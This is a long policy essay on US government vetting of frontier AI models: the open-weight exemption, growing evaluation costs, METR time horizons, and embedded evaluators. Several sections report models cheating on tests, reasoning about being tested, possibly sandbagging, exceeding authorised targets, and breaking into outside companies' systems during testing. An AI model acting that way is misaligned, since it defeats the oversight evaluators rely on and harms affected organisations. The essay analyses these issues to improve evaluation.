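The federal framework exempts open models, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption depends on how a company distributes a model, not on what the model can do. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed the framework's coverage among the matters the government had not explained.

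There are good reasons to exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. They were still behind the best closed models, and start-ups rely on them as a cheaper alternative. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* reports that a White House official told Reuters in November that the administration's policy was "strong support" for them. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had earlier organised a letter opposing "premature restrictions", and Microsoft and Palantir co-signed it. Luther Lowe of the start-up investor Y Combinator warned that a crackdown on open weights would hurt "little tech" companies trying to compete with the incumbents.

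Some smaller developers may also want their models reviewed, perhaps to win over customers who prefer reviewed models. Nolan reports that some companies working with open weights do not know whether they could submit a model. Letting any developer volunteer for the same tests would address this, provided the government had enough testers.

The case against the exemption is that a mistake with an open-weight model is much harder to correct. Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline and add a classifier. But *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Anyone with a copy can also try to train out its safeguards. If the government could test only one of two equally capable models before release, it should probably choose the open one.

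Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that capable open-weight models could help people develop biological weapons. His company sells access to closed models and would benefit from restrictions on open ones, while Nvidia benefits when more companies run their own models on its chips. These interests don't make either side wrong, but they are a good reason to rely on measurements where available.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an index of hacking ability. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open-weight model would match the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, by about March or April 2027. OpenAI could limit Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group, but nobody could similarly limit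 a model that people had already downloaded.

Removing the exemption would not solve the whole problem, because many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have little reason to give an unreleased model to the NSA. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to different AI models. Uren cites a congressional report from November which found that 60% of American requests through OpenRouter in August, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models. Most of those models were Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times more per token.

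Uren finds the report vague about the security risks to companies that use these models, and notes that some already take precautions. DoorDash, for example, treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. This reasonably addresses the concern that a Chinese model might contain a hidden flaw, but it does not protect DoorDash or anyone else from an attacker who uses the same model to break into their systems.

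American officials can test a foreign open-weight model as soon as its developer publishes it, without asking permission, but they cannot delay the release or have a weakness fixed first. Reviewing the best closed model could still help, because it shows officials roughly what attackers may be able to download half a year later. If officials told them what to look for, software companies and operators of critical infrastructure could use those months to repair the flaws that such a model would find.

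## Why testing takes more work as models become more capable

Testing a model takes more work as models become more capable, whether a compute count or a hacking score triggers the review. Models pass the existing tests, and harder ones take longer to build. Scores also vary with the tools and effort that testers allow. Some recent models cheat on tests or detect that they are being tested.

### Tests that models outgrow

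METR's best-known measure of how much models can do on their own is the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks and times them. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

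p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1 and the horizon is 4 hours, the model should complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

To place this curve, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. If a model completes nearly everything, its horizon could be just beyond the longest task or far beyond it. In the first half of 2026, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite took people 16 hours or longer. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

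The estimates had already been getting less precise. In November 2025 METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, a factor of less than five. Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later, got an estimate of about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Opus had solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, so METR could not put a good upper limit on its ability. Its estimate was twice that of the previous leader, which was only two months older, but Lee could not tell whether progress had sped up or the measurement was off. David Rein of METR emphasized that the measurement is extremely noisy.

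Models are also getting near-perfect scores on other tests. The Think Fast suite measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks in the analysis, compared with four for GPT-5.5.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that people worry too much about this, because METR's tasks still leave plenty of room to measure progress if a model has to succeed 80% or 95% of the time. He is right that a 50% success rate is low for someone who wants to rely on a model at work. In the example above, a model with a 4-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of only one hour at 80%. But METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result. Reliability also matters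 less for misuse, because an attacker who can try a hundred times may need to succeed only once.

METR updated its task suite on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the title of their report on the update that the capabilities relevant to AI research are "improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has more open-ended tasks, and METR estimates that some of its tasks would take people far longer than any in the old suite. The article gives no time horizon for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. METR does not promise to measure every release, and by the summer it had skipped several, including GPT-5.5. Earlier in the year, a METR researcher predicted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that colleagues "might struggle"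 to create software tasks hard enough to measure models through the end of 2026.

### The cost of longer tasks

Most of the tasks used in METR's original measurements took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Longer tasks cost more to prepare, mainly because METR has to pay people to do them.

An invented example gives an idea of the scale. Suppose an evaluator wants fifty tasks of 16 hours each and has three experts do every task:

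50 × 16 × 3 = 2,400 expert-hours

METR's original plot showed the length of task that models could complete doubling about every four months. If the evaluator's tasks have to keep pace, they will double in length three times in a year, from 16 hours to 128:

50 × 128 × 3 = 19,200 expert-hours

That is about ten people working full-time for a year. If task length doubled only every seven months, the long-run rate in METR's 2025 paper, the evaluator would still need about 7,900 hours.

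The real cost would be higher, because the calculation leaves out the work of writing the tasks and assumes that every expert finishes. METR uses only successful attempts to set a task's length, so each failed attempt adds hours without adding a measurement. The work would also be slow, since a 128-hour task takes one person more than three working weeks, even if the experts work in parallel.

An evaluator can save money by timing fewer people or asking experts to guess how long a task would take, and METR already does the second for some tasks. Either choice makes the estimate of the task's length less reliable. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes METR for taking its human times from an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its own peers. The criticism has merit, but a larger sample becomes unaffordable as tasks get longer.

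A task's length is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for models as tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond that, longer tasks were steadily harder. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A government that sets a threshold in hours cannot assume that models will approach it at a steady pace.

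A government may only need to know whether a model can do one dangerous thing, rather than how far its abilities extend. It can then use the same test for years without the work increasing. This works well for a fixed capability threshold, but less well once most new models cross it, because officials will then want to know which of those models are more dangerous, and the old test cannot distinguish between them.

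METR's older tasks differ from real work in more than length. They come with clear instructions and can be scored automatically, they involve no other people or agents, and mistakes rarely do lasting damage. Models do noticeably worse on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. METR had put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6, a model from February, at 12 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from data like these that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate the research tasks models can handle, and that the gap is widening.

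Naam's evidence is good, but OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the task lengths itself, and its staff know their projects far better than METR's contractors know METR's tasks. A task that takes an insider three hours might take a newcomer much longer. Either way, testers need tasks closer to real work, and a person usually has to judge the results. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored by hand. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, though newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

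### Chance

A model that breaks into a network on one attempt may fail on the next, so testers run the same test several times. Suppose that, on a simulated network like those of UK AISI, one model succeeds in six of ten runs and another in three. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true success rates that fit such a result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

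Here p is the share of successful runs, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives about 31–83% for the first model and 11–60% for the second.

The two ranges overlap a great deal, though this does not prove that the models are equally good. Comparing the models directly is also inconclusive, because if they had the same ability and nine successes between them, chance would split the successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. An official who restricted the first model and cleared the second could be acting on a chance difference. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve attempts at UK AISI's Zero Energy are much clearer evidence, though they would still be consistent with a true success rate as low as 76%.

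More runs narrow the ranges. If one model succeeds in 60 of 100 runs and the other in 30 of 100, the ranges are about 50–69% and 22–40%, and no longer overlap. At Zero Energy's median computing cost of $168 a run, 100 runs would cost about $16,800, which is little for a government or a large developer. Repeating a test that many times is much harder to afford when it requires biologists in a room for 16 hours.

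However, repeating the same tasks provides limited information. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR would have learned very little from running the first two groups another hundred times. To learn more, it would have needed more tasks of that length and people to time them. For the same reason, METR could not have fixed its problem above 16 hours by running its five longest tasks more often.

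### Tools, effort and scoring

Testers usually connect a language model to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages its work over many steps. METR first uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix faults that make the model fail for reasons unrelated to its abilities. It then runs the main tests, which take about 1,000 runs, and checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish, because a model that runs out can look less capable than it is.

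The whole process takes METR at least one to two weeks. The runs should take only about a day, but METR often has to restart them because its systems break or a task is faulty. Unreleased models take extra work because METR has to set up access controls and deal with unfamiliar software.

A model's score can change when the tests do, even if the model stays the same. When METR (2026) introduced a new version of its test suite in January, it recalculated the time horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's rose by 55%, and some older models' fell. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The new estimates generally stayed within the old margins of error, but a reader of the headline figures could easily have concluded that models had started improving faster.

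Test results also depend on the model's reasoning effort setting. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of runs on a test the company built after the Hugging Face incident. This appears to be the same test on which OpenAI measured 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort. Both figures could be correct, but a regulator who set a limit of 50% would have to specify which one counted.

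Testing every combination quickly comes to require a large number of runs. Three scaffolds, three levels of effort, and safeguards either on or off make 18 combinations, which takes 18,000 runs at 1,000 runs each. Most testers therefore pick a few combinations and hope that they include the one that matters. The choice gets harder as developers build systems in which several models work together. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a single model to a larger system adds new sources of variation.

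### Cheating and test awareness

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated on the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

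| How METR treated the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was several months older. The last is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

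Each rule for scoring a run in which the model cheated has a fault. Counting the run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it didn't show. Leaving the run out seems fairest but discards evidence. Sol had cheated on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative for METR, which is why the middle range is so wide.

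METR still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That was a reasonable judgement, but METR's own main test contributed little to it. METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, whose model it was assessing.

Detecting when models cheat on tests also takes human work. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and its staff look for others. Several reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide how to score them.

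A model that recognises a test can distort the results without breaking any rule, by behaving better than it otherwise would. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in an open statement quoted by NPR that it is getting harder to test how models act when they think nobody is watching. While testing Sol, METR saw it reasoning about the test environment.

For now, testers can often read a model's reasoning as it works. METR had access to Sol's raw reasoning and approved of OpenAI's practice of not training on it, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. But models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% time horizon on tasks done this way between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The same project had earlier forecast that models would exceed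 7 minutes by 2028. The estimate is rough, partly because the test suite had few tasks left that were hard enough for Astra. If it is about right, a model could do a fair amount of planning that never appears in the text testers read.

METR found Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it was obvious and OpenAI had noticed it. If a future model misbehaves much less, METR says it may become more worried, since the model might only have learned to avoid detection. METR writes that ordinary testing before release cannot show whether such a model is well-behaved or deceptive, because outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell the difference.

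### Tests that reached real systems

*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems during testing. The OpenAI break-in was at Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had accessed three companies' systems, and one of Meta's models reportedly hacked another company.

Tests of hacking ability used to pose little risk to outsiders because models were not good enough to get far. Testers now have to assume that a model might escape the test environment. According to Taylor, Hugging Face had found and stopped the break-in five days before OpenAI realised that its own test was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring had therefore failed at its most basic task, alerting the company that its models had left the test.

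Testers now have to isolate the test network, check that the isolation works, and keep logs that let them reconstruct what a model did. Whenever a test is running, including at night and on weekends, someone has to watch it and be able to stop it. Testers also need a plan for warning anyone a model reaches outside the test network. They have to repeat this work for every new test environment, which may be hard for a small non-profit.

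Isolation can also make a test less informative. A model with no internet connection cannot look up documentation or download tools, as a real attacker would, so its score may be too low. Testers can build a realistic imitation of the internet, but this takes time, and an imperfect one may reveal to the model that it is in a test. Connecting the model to the real internet avoids these problems but brings back the danger that isolation was meant to prevent. This extra work falls mainly on tests in which models act on computer systems, which are the main concern of the federal review. A test made up only of biology questions needs much less of it.

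OpenAI has published a rough indication of how much work this takes. The working weeks it recorded on safety and alignment research rose by 77% from January to September 2026, as it hired people and researchers moved from other work. Growth sped up significantly after the Hugging Face incident. The figure covers far more than containment, and OpenAI does not say how much of the increase went to testing.

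### What a 30-day review can and cannot establish

The federal review gives the government up to 30 days with a model. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

A month is enough to run tests that already exist. Officials could repeat METR's kind of evaluation and still have a week or two to investigate odd results. They could also compare the model with its predecessor under the same settings and try known jailbreaks on its safeguards. If they found a serious ability, that finding would be firm even though the review was short.

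Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, so an evaluation that took AEF-1's 20 working days would leave about one day for the developer to fix a fault and for officials to test the model again. Taylor, who helped set up CAISI's predecessor and now runs an AI company, compares current evaluations to testing a computer chip only at the end of the production line. The manufacturer learns that the chip has failed, but not which step caused the failure.

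A month is also too short to answer some questions. This autumn four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Some of their other evidence was weaker, such as employees' claims about their own productivity, which came from informal Slack polls and interviews. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the published report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders cannot check how well it supports the conclusion.

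One of the questions in developers' own safety policies is whether a model could speed up the development of its successors. Four people at METR needed 44 researcher-weeks to give a rough answer, though they were studying a whole company's research, which is a bigger job than testing one model. In a 30-day review, the same four people would have about 17 researcher-weeks.

A 30-day review also cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or that it will behave as well when it doesn't suspect it is being tested. A clean result means little unless the test was hard enough for the model, and hard tests can take months to build. UK AISI needed five months to build one, Zero Energy. If a new model passes every available test by day 20, officials will know that it is at least as capable as their hardest test requires, but they will have only ten days left to build a harder one.

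## Ways to make evaluation keep pace with new models

Testers can save time by automating some of their work, skipping tests that a model probably doesn't need, or relying on other people's results. All of these methods leave some models less closely examined, so a dangerous one could get through.

### Using models to test models

A language model can write test questions, play the part of a user in a long conversation, or mark another model's answers. This helps most when people would otherwise have to read transcripts. Suppose a tester has 10,000 transcripts, 20 of which show dangerous behaviour. If an automated grader catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, people have only about 119 left to read:

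(0.95 × 20) + (0.01 × 9,980) ≈ 119

The grader also misses one dangerous transcript, and staff who read only what it flags will never find it.

Designing a good test is harder to automate. The newest models came close to METR's standard this autumn but did not produce a useful design, so people probably still have to build tests like UK AISI's Zero Energy.

For now, models may be more useful for producing variations on tests that people have designed. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tried their tests on each other's models, often in long simulated conversations. Anthropic, quoted in VentureBeat, said that designing these scenarios involves more choices than one research team can explore. A model could write thousands of variations overnight, but they might all share that model's blind spots, so developers would still benefit from exchanging tests.

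### DualChem, a shared chemistry test

Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, has developed a chemistry benchmark called DualChem with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. The questions are realistic, and their answers could serve a good or a bad purpose, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests.

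Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. They generally answered about half correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models' judgements of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Models usually answered questions even when they identified them as dual-use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

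The best score leaves room to measure better models. With 600 questions, the margin of error from chance is also fairly small:

1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 / 600) ≈ 0.04

A score of 67% is therefore accurate to about four percentage points either way. That is enough to distinguish the best models from the average, but not to separate two models a couple of points apart.

After building the test, Scale could run it on all 30 models, and the government did not have to build its own. Scale also kept the questions secret. Keeping them secret gets harder the more the test is used, because a tester who runs a model on its developer's computers has to send the questions there.

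Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could "easily" do the same in any field the government chose. Scale would benefit from that work. It announced the partnership in February 2025, and its first benchmark appeared more than a year and a half later.

DualChem also cannot show by itself how much a model would help a novice make something dangerous. A correct answer might be in any textbook, or the novice might be unable to follow it in a laboratory. To measure the help a model gives, testers need to compare people who have the model with people who don't. DualChem is better suited to deciding which models need that more expensive study.

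### Cheap tests before expensive ones

Suppose an agency has to check 100 model versions in a year, and 10 of them could give serious help with a chemical weapon. It starts with automated questions, gives the suspicious versions simulated tasks with tools, and sends those that still look dangerous to human experts. The numbers here are invented:

| Stage | Cost per version | Versions tested | Dangerous versions among them | Dangerous versions caught |
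|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated questions | $2,000 | 100 | 10 | 9 |
| Simulated tasks | $20,000 | 27 | 9 | 8 |
| Expert testing | $200,000 | 14 | 8 | 8 |

The first stage also flags 18 harmless versions, and the second clears 12 of them. The whole programme costs $3.54 million, compared with $20 million to give every version the expert test.

The dangerous version that the first stage missed may do poorly on chemistry without a search tool but very well when it can search the literature. It had no search tool for the automated questions, so it scored below the cut-off. The simulated tasks include one and would probably have exposed the danger, but the agency never runs them on a version that has passed the questions. The experts never see it either. The developer releases the model and can truthfully tell customers that it went through the government's process.

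Better experts would not help, because the experts in this example already catch every dangerous version they see. Random checks would help only a little. Sending the experts five randomly chosen versions from the 73 cleared at the first stage would cost the agency another $1 million, with about a 7% chance of including the dangerous one.

The agency would do better to lower the first cut-off. Suppose the questions then flag all ten dangerous versions, along with 36 harmless ones. If the second stage catches nine of the ten and clears two-thirds of the harmless versions, 21 go to the experts. The programme would then cost $5.32 million, still little more than a quarter of the cost of testing everything. The first stage should therefore accept many false alarms in order to miss few dangerous versions.

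It should also cover each kind of danger separately, which the federal order's hacking benchmark does not. Adding stages helps less if they share a weakness. For example, a model that recognises tests and deliberately does badly could get past both the questions and the simulated tasks.

### Testing only what changed

If a developer adds a stricter filter to a model without retraining it, earlier capability tests on the version without safeguards should still be valid. Testers need only repeat the jailbreak tests and check that the filter does not block too many harmless requests. If the developer retrains the model, testers can trust far fewer of the old results.

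Even a small retest can fail to happen, as it did with GPT-5.5. After UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for the model in April 2026, OpenAI changed the safeguards. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But UK AISI could not properly test that version, so it could not confirm that the changes worked. A developer that wants to rely on partial retests has to leave time for them and give the testers the version it will release.

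METR has also tried to avoid repeating work by assessing companies periodically instead of assessing each model. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer and then a public one, after the developers had approved which confidential facts it could disclose.

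A company that releases ten versions in a year then needs no more of these assessments than one that releases two. The assessments suit things that change slowly, such as how well a company monitors its own agents. They are poorly suited to catching a dangerous new ability, because a model with that ability could be released the week after one assessment and be in wide use before the next.

### Sharing results between agencies and countries

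When Scale AI and the US AI Safety Institute announced their partnership in 2025, Scale said developers would be able to test a model once and share the results with AI safety institutes around the world. The institutes' network then had ten member nations. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing operations, which would be slow, expensive and unlikely to meet demand.

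For this to work, the institutes would need to know which version Scale had tested and with what tools, effort and safeguards. They would also need permission to exchange the results. The NSA's benchmark is classified, so an ally might learn that a model had crossed the threshold without being able to check why. Governments can also withdraw permission for political reasons. TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* reports that the Trump administration blocked the transfer of American models to UK AISI until this autumn.

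Duplicate testing is also less wasteful than it looks, because one institute can catch dangerous models that the other misses. Suppose two institutes each miss one dangerous model in five, for unrelated reasons. If the second accepts the first's result instead of running its own tests, one dangerous model in five goes undetected. If both test, only one in 25 does.

Institutes could reduce this risk by sharing a test's transcripts and settings as well as its conclusion. A British tester could then look for mistakes in an American test without paying to run it again, and British officials could apply their own threshold. A second independent test is probably worth the money for the few models that come close to a threshold.

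### Private evaluators and their conflicts of interest

Private organisations can add specialists and testing capacity, but most of them need the developers' cooperation, and some need the developers' money.

Anthropic will directly pay its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

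On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that, to be independent, evaluators should not have other significant business with frontier AI companies or accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the first condition because, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. This gives Accenture, Faculty's parent company, a reason to keep Anthropic happy, even if Faculty's testers are honest.

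METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but its critics point to personal ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field is small and that people who have worked at the companies are well placed to judge models. Banning former employees would exclude many of the people who best understand these systems, so it seems better to disclose the ties and keep people off cases where they have a personal interest.

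Evaluators also depend on developers for access, which can give them a reason to be careful about what they publish even when they aren't paid. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the break-in, but spent six days there over three trips. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after they had noticed gaps. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they stood by their findings but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote, edited and redacted the report.

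In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse to weaken these pressures. It would accredit evaluators against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an evaluator to each audit. A developer could then no longer choose a lenient evaluator or threaten to hire a different one next time.

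The fees are optional, so the developers with the most to hide might stay out. Accreditation also needs agreed standards, and researchers still disagree about what many tests show. The argument for a federal body is in some tension with Garcia and Siegel Singh's expectation that recent Supreme Court decisions will expose federal agencies to more partisan influence. Their clearinghouse would need protection from it too.

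Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a different problem, making sure that evaluators' access produces useful results. A neutral clearinghouse could send a well-qualified team into a company and still learn little if the team saw only selected records. The team might also find strong evidence that nobody outside could check. The clearinghouse would therefore have to set terms for access and publication as well as choose the evaluators.

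### What embedded evaluators are allowed to see

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for a longer period and can follow a model through training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and was seeking this kind of work, but its argument is sound. One of the models in the break-in had not been released, so a test just before release would have come too late.

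In September 2026 Amodei promised to embed evaluators at Anthropic, and Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's, including the chance to watch training and speak to staff. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

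OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describe what each will do:

| Evaluator | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and staff; two public reports |
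| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within that run; the monitoring study is only provisionally agreed |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour after post-training | Will look for possible improvements |

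This gives Apollo much better access than a few days with a finished model would. Apollo can query versions of the model saved during training and examine the rewards used to train them. This lets it check whether training encouraged deception, which is hard to tell from a model's final answers.

Outside evaluators still have much less access than employees. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Its researchers can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If another employee contacts them, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She also said that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages,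 where they might learn about problems nobody had thought to list.

OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Narrow limits are reasonable for a first trial, but Altman had promised more, and evaluators whom the company steers towards agreed questions are less likely to find unexpected faults.

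Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would make even approved interviews less useful.

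### Why developers limit access and publication

Developers worry most that evaluators will carry trade secrets to competitors. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. The second measure would reduce leaks, but it would also quickly exhaust the small supply of evaluators. METR, for example, has recently worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

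Anthropic also has a safety reason for withholding evidence. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details Anthropic redacted from METR's study of the company's research pace were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for moving faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

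The concern that the redacted material could serve as a roadmap is plausible, because a method that doubles one company's pace could speed up others. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing material was dangerous to publish and how much was only commercially valuable.

The study shows how large the difference between access and evidence can be. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on training, computing and unreleased models (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. They did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely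 and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026), but the public still has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

Under OpenAI's terms with Apollo, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

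A government evaluator with the right security clearance could also read the evidence that was redacted and say publicly whether it supports the conclusion. This would protect the developer's secrets and give the public a second opinion, though readers would still have to trust the developer and the evaluator because they couldn't check the evidence themselves.

### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer states the conclusion, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Reviewers can then concentrate on the weakest claim instead of repeating every test.

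Apollo's work at OpenAI follows a similar pattern. It will examine four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert attempts to work against its developer:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- Testers could detect the reasoning behind it.

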